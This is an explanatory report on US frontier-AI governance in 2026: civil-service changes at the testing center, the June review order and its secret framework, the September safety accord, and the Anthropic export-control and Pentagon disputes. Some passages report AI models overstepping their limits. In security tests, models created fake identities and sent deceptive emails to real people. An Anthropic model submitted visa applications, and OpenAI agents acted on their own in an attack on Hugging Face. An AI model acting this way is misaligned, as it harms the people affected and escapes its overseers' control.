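Most career staff can contest a dismissal before an outside board, and their agency has to justify it. Staff in Schedule Policy/Career, a new class of federal job, have weaker protections, including different rights to notice and appeal when an agency suspends or dismisses them. The class covers career posts of a "confidential, policy-determining, policy-making, or policy-advocating" character, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Schedule Policy/Career* (2026). People in these posts remain career staff in name, so an agency is not supposed to hire them for their politics.

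Trump first ordered a similar scheme in October 2020, and President Biden revoked it. Trump revived it by executive order on his first day back in office. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets the government's employment rules, published the final regulation in February 2026. The Economic Policy Institute's *OPM finalizes regulation enabling firing federal employees for political reasons* (2026) reports that the regulation affects about 50,000 employees, or 2 per cent of the federal workforce, and that agencies could remove them quickly for reasons that include "subversion of presidential directives".

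The President decides which posts go into the new class, so it is unclear whether AI specialists' posts will be included. A scientist who measures how often a model completes a cyberattack has little to do with making policy. There is a stronger case for including a manager who chooses which risks the Center tests, or an official who drafts guidance on when a developer should report an incident. A broad reading of "policy-advocating" could cover much of the work of writing standards.

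OPM (2026) defends the rule as a way to hold influential officials accountable, and says it preserves the bans on political discrimination and on retaliation against whistleblowers. Presidents of both parties have complained about officials who delay policies they dislike, and an elected government needs some remedy. The weak point is that the employing agency will now enforce those bans for these employees, instead of the Office of Special Counsel, which is a separate agency. A tester who believed her department had punished her for an unwelcome result would have to complain to that same department.

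Skye Perryman, who leads the legal group Democracy Forward, argues that the rule "opens the door to politically motivated firings and hirings", according to Federal News Network's *Trump administration advances plan to strip job protections from career federal employees* (2026). The rule could affect testing even if nobody is dismissed, because employees who can lose their jobs over a finding have a reason to soften it.

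Judges in Washington and Maryland paused the first lawsuits against the scheme until the final regulation appeared (Bloomberg Government, *Trump’s Rule Over Federal Worker Firings Exhumes Lawsuits*, 2026). Unions and public-service groups then filed a combined challenge on March 4 (Bloomberg Government, *Unions Re-up Suit Against Trump Rule for Federal Worker Firings*, 2026). Trump issued a further order, Executive Order 14410, on June 3, and the challengers in a Washington case added it to their claims on June 24 (Protect Democracy, *Amended Complaint*, 2026). They argue that the scheme strips employees of protections that Congress required.

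The challengers also face a procedural obstacle, because the law that normally requires agencies to consult the public before making a binding rule does not apply to the President. OPM therefore left the placement of jobs to an executive order. The Congressional Research Service thinks the steps agencies take to carry out the order could probably still be challenged for lack of public consultation. If the scheme survives, the next President could also use it to replace officials whom Trump's appointees hired.

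### How turnover reaches enforcement

The Center cannot fine anyone, so losing its staff does not directly stop any case, but it would make it harder for other bodies to get the evidence they need. If a developer advertised that its model would refuse to help attack a company's network, and the FTC suspected that this was false, investigators would need a test that a court would trust, enough access to the model to run it, and some record of how the model and its rivals had performed before.

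Such a test involves many judgments that are easy to lose when staff leave. For example, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a test on a simulated corporate network that takes 32 steps to attack. The testers gave the model ten attempts, with a fixed limit on how much text it could process in each. On average it reached step 17, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models, and it completed the whole attack once.

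A higher limit might have produced a higher score. The testers also switched off some safeguards on the American models to measure their maximum capability, so the scores are a poor guide to how the public versions behave. Staff who know why their predecessors made such choices can adapt the test for a court case. A new team with only the scores might not realise that they aren't directly comparable.

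Good documentation reduces this danger. The Center's drafts on uplift and on automated tests, the second announced in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, turn some of its staff's knowledge into instructions that others can use. There is little sign so far that the technical team has stopped functioning. It helped assess Kimi K3 within a week of the model's release, three days after news broke of Fall's resignation. If the specialists leave as their directors did, there is a serious risk that the Center will lose its methods, but the public evidence doesn't show that this has happened.

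Access depends on trust because developers can refuse it. Cooperation has benefited both sides. OpenAI said its work with NIST helped uncover two previously unknown vulnerabilities, according to CyberScoop. A company might share less if it believed that political staff could use the results against it or pass them to a better-connected rival. The removal of Burns gave Anthropic in particular some reason to worry.

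Other developers have not obviously withdrawn. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* describes a new testing partnership with the Center, and OpenAI publicly called for a stronger Center shortly before the June directive. These statements are only weak evidence of trust, since a company may welcome a testing body partly because the body cannot punish it.

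Transformer reports that when OpenAI and Anthropic published safety documents for their leading models in 2026, both listed several vulnerabilities that the British institute had found and none from the Center. The difference could reflect staff numbers, confidentiality or less useful work. Transformer also reports that in May the Commerce Department removed, without explanation, a web page describing testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. The Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) argues that cuts to agencies and openness to outside interests undermine trust in federal oversight of AI. Developers are still cooperating, which suggests that some trust remains.

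The loss of a public record is much better documented. If the Center had published its results, the FTC could compare them with the developer's advertising before opening a case. State attorneys general and business customers could also make that comparison, so false claims would be riskier. Unpublished results help only the officials who receive them. The Center has agreed to support tests of AI that the government buys, so a federal purchaser might reject a weak product because of a report that private customers never see.

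Secrecy also makes favouritism hard to detect. If the Center found the same weakness in two companies' models and the government acted against only one company, the other company's customers would have no official finding to cite, and the punished company might never learn that its rival had failed the same test.

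## Who decides whether a powerful new model is safe to release?

Legally, the company that built a model decides when to release it. No federal statute requires a safety test first, and the June 2026 order that invited developers to share their models with the government leaves the decision with them. In practice, the White House has had a lot of influence. That same month, OpenAI delayed a public launch at the government's request and released the model widely only after officials agreed. The government has since written rules for such reviews but has kept them secret.

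In the September accord, six companies added promises about how they will police themselves. Neither the order nor the accord gives any official the power to declare a model unsafe and keep it off the market.

### What the June 2026 order provides

President Trump had planned to sign a broader version of the order on May 21 but put it off, saying that he disliked "certain aspects" of it. He reportedly did so after calls from David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and other technology leaders (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). Tom's Hardware reported that the abandoned draft would have asked developers for 90 days of access to a model before its release. The order Trump signed on June 2 asks for up to 30. A 90-day review would have given testers three times as long to find a danger, but it could also have used up much of a new model's lead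 over its rivals, because leading developers replace their models every few months.

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), published in the Federal Register, gave three departments 60 days to produce a benchmark and a framework for how developers and the government deal with each other. The benchmark is a classified process for testing a model's "advanced cyber capabilities", with a threshold above which the model counts as a "covered frontier model".

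| Official or agency | Role under the order |
|---|---|
| Treasury Secretary | Helps to build the benchmark and the framework |
| NSA, for the Defense Secretary | Helps to build both; its director decides which models are covered |
| CISA, for the Homeland Security Secretary | Helps to build both; its director advises on which models are covered |
| National Cyber Director, for the White House chief of staff | Advises on building both and on which models are covered |
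| The President's science and technology adviser | Advises on building both and on which models are covered |
| NIST, for the Commerce Secretary | Advises on building both |

The NSA director must consult two White House officials before designating a model but does not have to consult NIST, even though the Center inside NIST has tested frontier models since 2024. The director may still ask the Center for help.

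For a developer, the procedure has three steps:

1. The developer asks whether a model it is working on is covered, and the NSA director decides.
2. If the model is covered, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing it with "other trusted partners". The framework is meant to protect the company's secrets during that time.
3. The developer and the government together choose the trusted partners, who get the model before everyone else. A bank or a power company could then use it to find and repair weaknesses in its own software before criminals have a similar tool.

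The order sets no standard that a model must meet before release, and it gives no official the power to refuse or delay a release. It also includes no procedure for responding if the testers find something alarming on the thirtieth day. Its benchmark measures only hacking ability, so the order would not cover a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at hacking.

The order also states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". This clause limits only how officials may read that section. It does not stop them from restricting a model under another law, and a separate clause preserves the powers agencies already have by statute. Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department used its export-control powers to make Anthropic withdraw two models. Critics see this as contradicting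 the no-licensing clause. Legally it probably didn't, but it showed developers that the clause offered them little protection.

Companies would also have trouble challenging a review in court. Like most executive orders, this one creates no enforceable rights, so a company could not sue under it over a review that was unfair or took too long.

### A framework that the public cannot read

On August 3, 2026, the White House announced that it had finished the framework on time. It would not say what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft. The order classifies the benchmark but not the framework, so many observers had expected the framework to be made public. An official told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't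 mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

The framework was still unpublished on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It was also unpublished on October 13, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, listed basic points that remained unclear, including which models the framework covers and whether it stops a developer from sharing a model with foreign governments. There has been no sign of its release since.

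Most of what is known about the framework comes from people who attended briefings or spoke to attendees. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* that the framework covers closed models, whose inner workings the developer keeps private, if they are "state-of-the-art" and present a national security risk. One person familiar with the briefing said that officials had not clearly defined either condition. The government wants to receive each model in nearly the form the company plans to launch. Officials from several agencies will review the model and hold it in a secure environment that logs who uses it.

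The framework also reportedly limits employees' access to their own company's model during the review. That could matter a good deal for safety, because companies often use a new model internally for some time before they sell it, and an unreleased OpenAI model played a part in the attack on Hugging Face. But the limit would last no more than 30 days, apply only to companies that volunteered, and probably come late in development, when staff may already have been using the model for months.

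Open-weight models appear to fall outside the framework. This may help their developers, who would face one less obstacle before a launch, but Nolan found that some of them fear losing cautious customers, who may prefer a closed model that the government has examined. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that officials also left most of these developers out of the preview, and that groups from the left and the right have asked the government to publish the framework. Excluding open-weight models is also odd on security grounds, since the Chinese models that worry Washington most are open-weight.

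There is a reasonable case for keeping the tests secret. A detailed list of hacking tasks could help attackers, and a developer who knew the exact threshold could train a model to score just below it. The case for keeping the framework's procedures secret is much weaker, because knowing how long a review may last or who hears an appeal would not help anyone carry out an attack.

De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, suggests a precedent for publishing a threshold while keeping the methods of assessment classified. US export rules on encryption did this for decades, using the length of the key in bits as the public threshold. The European Union likewise publishes the criteria its AI Act uses to classify AI systems, as the law firm Cooley notes in *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026).

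The encryption precedent only partly fits AI, because a company cannot know how well a model hacks until it has trained and tested it, whereas it already knows how long its encryption key is. The amount of computing used in training is easier to predict, and Biden's order relied on it. But De Mooy acknowledges that a developer can make a model much more capable after the main training run with little extra computing. She would therefore use a published number only as a first screen, backed by tests of what the model can do. A small company could learn more from even a rough public screen than it can find out now.

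The table shows what different people can learn from the public record.

| Who is asking | What they can learn | What they cannot learn |
|---|---|---|
| A developer that officials have not briefed | The review is voluntary, concerns hacking ability and lasts up to 30 days | Whether its next model will be covered, and how to contest a decision |
| A business customer | Whatever the developer chooses to announce | Whether the government reviewed the model, what it found, and why other organisations got the model first |
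| Congress | The text of the order and which officials are responsible | The framework's terms, the number of reviews and their results |

When the government made Anthropic withdraw its models in June, the businesses that had built products on them got no warning and could not look up the conditions for regaining access. Congress is better placed than the public to get this information because it can demand documents and hold hearings, and several senators have written to the administration asking for details. But members can hardly judge whether the reviews work if they do not know how many models the government has reviewed or how long the reviews took.

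Outside researchers face the same difficulty. Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, says the public cannot judge "the quality or the relevance" of benchmarks it is not allowed to see. Fortune (2026) reported that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a foreign-policy think tank, called the decision not to publish "baffling" and objected to regulating such an important technology with "secret, voluntary rules".

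### Is it licensing in all but name?

Adam Conner's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that the United States now licenses frontier models without admitting it. Conner, who also wrote the October list of open questions, says that no single measure amounts to a licence, but that the administration now sets the standards for models, influences who gets them early and decides when the public may have them, all without a vote in Congress. He sees the export controls on Anthropic as an implicit threat to any company that might refuse to comply.

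Conner worries most about abuse. A President could hold back one company's model and clear a rival's, perhaps a rival in which his family had invested. He could name his own party's national committee a trusted partner in an election year and leave out the other party's. Conner presents these cases as hypothetical, but secrecy would make a real one hard to discover.

Some of the administration's critics on the right use the same label. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Nolan that a "de facto licensing regime" was taking shape behind closed doors. He expected it to be "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than Biden's approach. Thierer objects to the burden on companies. Conner shares his diagnosis but wants Congress to give Presidents a temporary power to restrict dangerous models, subject to disclosure and court review.

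The administration says participation is voluntary, and The Next Web reports that companies can decline without penalty under the order. White House spokeswoman Liz Huston called the order a "common-sense approach of collaborating with industry", according to IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists.

Defenders can add that informality helps when the technology changes this fast. White House review of a commission's draft rule can last 120 days, and a rule with a fixed threshold might be out of date before it took effect. The order instead tells agencies to "develop and maintain" the benchmark, which lets them raise or lower the threshold as models improve. A request to limit a launch is also milder than a ban, and officials can withdraw it quickly.

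In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during security tests, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Nolan reports. The models created fake identities and sent deceptive emails. The institute had given them internet access and switched off some safeguards, so the results do not show how the public versions behave. They do help explain why a government would want to see such models early. Even De Mooy, a severe critic of the secrecy, accepts that reviewing them before release is reasonable in principle.

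#### The launch of GPT-5.6

OpenAI's release of GPT-5.6 is the best available test of the two descriptions. The company told the government about its plans and the model's abilities before the June 26 launch. At the government's request, it then gave the model only to a small group of partners and told the government who they were. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called this "bad news" in his announcement and wrote that the company had planned to open the model to everyone that day. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch, as quoted by the Center for American Progress.

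Parts of this episode support the administration. OpenAI agreed to a request and received no order. The delay lasted about two weeks, about half the 30 days the June order allows for testing. Partners could use the model during the delay, and the public eventually got access. Conner does not allege that anyone explicitly threatened OpenAI.

But OpenAI plainly did not want the delay, and it had seen from Anthropic's shutdown what the government could do. According to De Mooy, the shutdown lasted 19 days from an order that took effect on June 12, so it would still have been in force when OpenAI received the request. The request also went further than the June order that provides for early access for testers and trusted partners. That order does not let the government decide when the early-access stage ends, but OpenAI waited for officials to end it.

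In this case, "licensing" describes what happened better than "voluntary". Even that comparison may be too kind to the government, because a licence applicant can normally read the criteria, gets a decision with reasons and can appeal against a refusal. OpenAI had no published criteria, no fixed end date and no appeal. It could legally have said no, but it would have had to guess at the consequences.

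The government restricted the Anthropic and OpenAI models in June, before it had finished the framework, so both cases are better evidence of how the White House acts without written rules than of how the framework works. The finished version may contain a firm time limit or a way to appeal. If it does, the government could easily answer the critics by publishing those parts.

De Mooy proposes letting a company release its model when the review period runs out, unless the government invokes a specific legal power and gives its reasons. Officials could still act quickly against a dangerous model, but they could no longer extend a review indefinitely by asking for more time.

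Companies have reason to plan for a review even though the framework is called voluntary. The law firm Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) advised developers in June to consider whether their launch schedules should allow for the 30 days, and said the framework could become a foundation for heavier federal oversight.

### What six companies promised in September

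The September accord deals with how companies run themselves, not with the release of a particular model. Its formal title is the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, and the signers are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI. Microsoft is not among them, although it took part in the talks on the June framework. According to Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, and Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*, the companies made four commitments:

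- **Controls.** Each company will monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, and will keep them from hacking into other systems.
- **An internal team.** Staff responsible for oversight will have enough authority to do the job.
- **Outside audits.** Independent auditors will assess the controls.
- **Board oversight.** An independent committee of the company's board will review reports on its progress.

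These promises are broader than the June order in one useful way, because they cover whether a model follows its developer's intentions as well as how well it can hack. But none of them makes a release depend on the outcome of an audit, so on the published terms a company could keep all four and still launch a model its own auditor considered dangerous.

The White House announced no means of enforcement. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". He justified relying on self-policing by saying that outsiders find it very hard to examine such complex models. The people who understand a frontier model best do usually work for the company that built it, but the Center and its British counterpart have found vulnerabilities in these companies' models, so outside examination is possible.

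Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called the accord "a start". Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, argued that only legal liability and regulation would reduce the risks, because the public bears the consequences of developers' unsafe decisions. Duball calls the accord a stopgap, since Trump opposes federal legislation and Congress has not been able to agree on any.

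The promises had no dates for two months, until the companies and the administration's task force agreed on a timetable on December 3. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) describes the timetable, based on the White House's statement.

| Deadline | What each company has said it will do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
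| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Put minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to have independent board members meet and check whether the company is complying |

The dates make the accord somewhat easier to check. In January, a reporter or a member of Congress can ask each company to name its auditor, and a company that has none will have missed a clear deadline. The later commitments are weaker, because each company writes its own minimum standards and so is unlikely to fail them, and it only has to "aim" to hold the board meeting.

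According to Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, there is no deadline for an auditor to finish its work or for the full set of safeguards to be in operation. Faisal adds that nobody has defined the "critical areas" in which the companies are supposed to monitor their models' behaviour.

### The Super Intelligence Force

On October 4, Trump announced that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, would chair the Super Intelligence Force, with FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson as a vice-chair (Ruberry 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). The other vice-chairs are Emil Michael of the Pentagon and Scott Kupor, who runs OPM, the government's personnel office. Michael Kratsios, the President's science adviser, also attended the meeting on December 3.

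None of the four leaders comes from NIST, which knows most about testing models in the open, or from its parent, the Commerce Department. The President can dismiss all four leaders, including Ferguson since the Slaughter decision. The Force should therefore be able to get quick answers from several agencies, but it may struggle to give the President advice he does not want. Trump has also asked his council of science advisers for a report on AI risks. If the council publishes its findings, the public could compare the companies' new controls with the dangers the government's advisers consider most serious.

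The Force adopted its charter in mid-October, according to *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). It started work with a 120-day deadline, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). If the 120 days began when the Force adopted its charter, they end in February 2027.

The Force's first action was to tell AI companies to report incidents in which their models misbehave. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) cites a State Department spokesman as saying that an Anthropic model had submitted visa applications during testing. The Force warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated".

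Incident reports would be valuable because a weakness that one company finds may also exist in its rivals' models. But neither the warning nor the voluntary accord creates a legal duty to report. The Force has influence through its leaders' other jobs. Ferguson's agency can compel companies to answer questions, and Michael's department buys AI, so companies have good reason to answer a letter from the Force whether or not they have to.

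### Who would check, and what would follow a breach?

At first, the companies would check themselves. The internal team and the board committee are part of the company, and the company chooses and pays the auditor. Listed companies also pay their financial auditors, but securities law regulates those auditors' independence. No comparable federal rules exist for AI auditors. The published timetable does not cover how much access an auditor must have to unreleased models, whether it may publish its findings, or whether the government will receive them.

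The White House has not publicly assigned any agency to verify the results. The Center could test whether a company's controls work, but it has few staff, and officials told it in June to stop publishing reviews of models. Faisal reports that the task force will communicate with the companies through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. A single channel may be efficient and could give every signer the same information, but it places an organisation the companies control between the companies and the officials who are supposed to watch them.

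The accord sets no penalty for a breach, but a company that misses a deadline could still get into trouble in several other ways, which depend on different people.

A false public statement could lead to a deception case at the FTC. The agency could fairly easily prove that a company that claimed to have hired an auditor had none, but a claim to have "minimum internal standards" would be nearly impossible to disprove, because the company decides what they are. Any such case would also put Ferguson in an awkward position, because he is negotiating safety promises with Anthropic and OpenAI as a leader of the Force while his agency investigates both companies. He could use what he learns in one role to ask better questions in the other, but he might hesitate to expose the failure of an accord that he helps to run. When Trump listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI, he named the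 Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA, but not the FTC.

The Justice Department may have given the promises some indirect legal weight. On the same day as the new deadlines, it issued guidance on how prosecutors should judge the compliance programmes of companies that develop or use AI. Officials highlighted controls on AI agents, monitoring and independent testing, according to EconoTimes' *Justice Department Sets Corporate Compliance Guidance for Super Intelligence*. These closely resemble what the six companies promised in September. Missing the accord's deadlines would not be a crime, but a company under investigation for something else, such as an AI agent breaking into another firm's computers, might be treated more harshly if it had neglected them.

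Private lawsuits don't depend on the administration. OpenAI already faces a state-law class action in a California court over the Hugging Face attack. The plaintiffs argue that OpenAI is not excused because its agents acted on their own. In such a case, a company's written promise to prevent hacking could become evidence of what it knew it should do.

The White House could still punish companies informally, which is probably what they fear most. It could respond to a broken promise with a critical post, a lost contract or another export-control letter, and it could ignore the same lapse by a company it liked. The accord sets no penalties and therefore no limits on them, so a company that missed the December deadline could not predict the response.

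## Can the government stop or punish a single AI company?

The government can force a company to take an AI product offline within a day and cut the company off from federal customers, without first writing a general rule or going to court. It did both to Anthropic in 2026. In March, the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk after a dispute over military use of its Claude models. In June, the Commerce Department sent it an export-control letter, and in response Anthropic shut down two models worldwide for 19 days.

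The legal basis for both measures is in dispute. The Commerce Department withdrew its letter a week after a customer sued over it, and two courts have reached opposite conclusions about the Pentagon's label.

### How one letter took two models offline

Anthropic itself worried about the hacking abilities of its Mythos models. In April it shared an early version only with selected organisations, so they could fix weaknesses in their software. On June 9 it released Fable 5, a public version with added safeguards. A person close to the company said the government had helped test Fable 5 and approved its release, according to a Reuters report in Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

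Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, an is-informed letter about Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic now needed a licence to export either model or to give access to any foreign national anywhere in the world, including its own employees in the United States. Lutnick wrote that the models might reach military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern, and he threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties". The company could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, The Next Web (2026) reported, so it switched both models off for everyone.

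The trigger seems to have been a warning from another American company. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), that company told senior officials that researchers had found a way past the safeguards. Anthropic replied that the method had uncovered only minor flaws, which other public models could also find. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting Anthropic.

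Anthropic's engineers met officials almost every day. On June 26 Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, but he left the restriction on Fable 5 in place. He lifted both restrictions on June 30, and the public could use Fable 5 again the next day, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

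It is unclear what Anthropic agreed to in return. Chatham House, a British foreign-policy institute, says only that the company was coordinating with the government on giving Mythos to more organisations, including foreign ones, and does not report any change to the safeguards.

The danger was serious enough to justify acting quickly. Without its safeguards, Anthropic's Fable 5 could reportedly find unknown weaknesses in software and write working code to exploit them. Mayer Brown, which doubts much of the legal reasoning, accepts that public evidence supported the fear about foreign military intelligence. Anthropic had released the model because it trusted the safeguards, so a real way around them would have weakened the case for releasing it. Anthropic's point about minor flaws was only partly reassuring, since a more skilled attacker might have found worse ones.

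But the shutdown also took the models away from people using them for defence. The European Union had gained access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiation and lost it within days. Chatham House argues that excluding allies and foreign AI safety institutes weakened the cooperation needed in a crisis.

### Is using a model online an "export"?

The Commerce Department has long used is-informed letters. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that it regularly sends them to American makers of chips and chipmaking equipment about particular customers, often before it publishes a wider rule. A letter about every foreigner in the world was unprecedented. Lutnick cited two legal grounds for it:

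- **Emerging technology.** The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before.
- **Military intelligence.** A department regulation lets it require a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela.

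The military-intelligence ground is an odd basis for restricting users in Canada or Britain. Commerce could answer that a hostile agency can easily open an account through a friendly country. That might be a good reason for a worldwide control, but the regulation ties the power to specific countries.

Both grounds also require an export, and it is doubtful that there was one. An ordinary customer types a question, which travels to Anthropic's computers, and gets an answer back. The model itself does not move. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* and Mayer Brown analyse the problem in detail, and the argument has four steps:

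1. **Is the model a controlled item?** Export law covers goods, software and "technology", which means information needed to develop, produce or use something else. A model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, might count. But Commerce had never treated a whole model as controlled technology, and Lutnick did not name any item that these models were needed to make. A Biden-era rule would have controlled some weights, but the Trump administration abandoned it in May 2025.

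2. **Did Anthropic send the technology abroad?** A foreign customer never receives the weights. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department took the view that using software remotely is not an export if the user doesn't receive the underlying technology or source code. The opinions were still on its website in June 2026.

3. **Did Anthropic "release" the technology to foreigners in the United States?** If a company reveals controlled technology to a foreign national on American soil, the law treats this as an export to that person's home country. Commerce explained in 2016 that merely potential access is not a release. A customer sees the model's answers but not its weights, design or source code. The government had a better argument about foreign engineers at Anthropic who work directly with the weights.

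4. **Can the answers give the technology away?** This is probably the department's best argument. In a process called distillation, a rival sends a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has warned that Chinese laboratories do this. The Harvard Law Review essay replies that the rules on releases exclude object code, the form of a program that computers run, even though an engineer can laboriously work back from it to the source code.

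The comparison with object code is imperfect, because distillation may be a much more practical way to copy what matters about a model. But it shows that the existing rules allow some risk of copying. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, has also suggested that an individual answer could be controlled technology if it helped someone build a controlled item. Working attack code might come close to meeting that test. But Lutnick restricted the models, not particular kinds of answer.

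Congress was also considering the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would let the Commerce Department regulate remote access. Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that the department lacked this power. But members of Congress sometimes propose laws only to remove doubt, so the bill is weaker evidence than the department's own opinions, which are hard to reconcile with the letter.

Legion LegalTech, a startup with employees in Canada that had built litigation software on Fable 5, sued the government in Washington on June 23. It argued that the order exceeded the Export Control Reform Act and interfered with its contractual right to use the model, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). It also argued that the model and its answers were "informational materials", which a related sanctions law protects. The outcome of the suit is unclear, but Lutnick lifted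 the restriction a week after Legion sued, which probably left nothing for a judge to block.

The department had a more regular option. Mayer Brown suggests that it could publish a control on all models above a stated technical threshold, using a temporary category that export law already provides for newly sensitive items. Other developers would then know whether the restriction applied to them. Just Security points out that Commerce may have no tool except private orders to individual companies unless the government accepts broader AI safety regulation. That helps explain why officials used a letter, but not why they sent one only to Anthropic.

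### The quarrel over military use

Anthropic already had reason to suspect the government's motives, because in April the White House had reportedly removed Collin Burns from the Center for having worked at Anthropic. The main dispute, however, was over two clauses in Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out the history.

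American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms allowed them to use it for work such as analysing foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon worked with these limits for about two years. During that time it gave the company a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting and awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million.

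In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" of its model, Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to make lethal decisions alone, and that surveillance law had not caught up with what AI could do. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing the two restrictions and could not see how the military used the model.

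Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on February 24, 2026. Hegseth called the company's concerns "understandable" but gave it three days to accept the Pentagon's wording. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on February 26.

The next afternoon, President Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation. He added that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic, even on work unrelated to defence. He signed the formal designation on March 3. According to Chatham House, no American company had received one before.

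The two clauses were a kind of safety rule, because they ruled out uses for which the developer thought its model was unsafe or open to abuse. The dispute was therefore about whether the developer or its military customer should have the final say on such uses.

### Two statutes and two courts

Hegseth relied on two statutes, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts. It filed both cases on March 9 (Hickey, 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination*).

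| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | A defence law that Congress wrote in 2010 | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Key words | An "adversary" may sabotage a system, maliciously add functions "or otherwise subvert" it | Covers sabotage, malicious functions and data extraction, and adds "or otherwise manipulate" |
| Court | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |
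| Emergency ruling | March 26: Lin blocked the designation | April 8: the judges left it in force |
| Main ruling | August 27: unlawful | September 25: lawful, by two votes to one |

Lin's March 26 injunction also stopped agencies from carrying out the President's ban and Hegseth's boycott. It left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier by lawful means. According to National Review's *No, the D.C. Circuit Did Not Give Trump a Victory over Anthropic*, the administration complied, and government employees and contractors continued to use Claude.

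On April 8, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation. The judges accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm. But they weighed one company's financial losses against the risk of courts managing how the military obtains AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. They agreed to hear the case quickly.

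These conflicting results help to explain a statement by Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had negotiated with Anthropic and is now a vice-chair of the Super Intelligence Force. He insisted that Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk" despite a judge's ruling, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*. No judge had suspended the designation under the 2018 act, so his statement did not necessarily defy the court.

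### The government's case

The government argues that a private supplier should not decide which lawful operations the military may carry out. Michael said that Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reports that a government lawyer described this at a hearing in May as a demand for "an operational veto". Voters can remove a President who misuses the military, but they cannot remove Anthropic's executives. A commander also needs to know before an operation begins that the software will be available.

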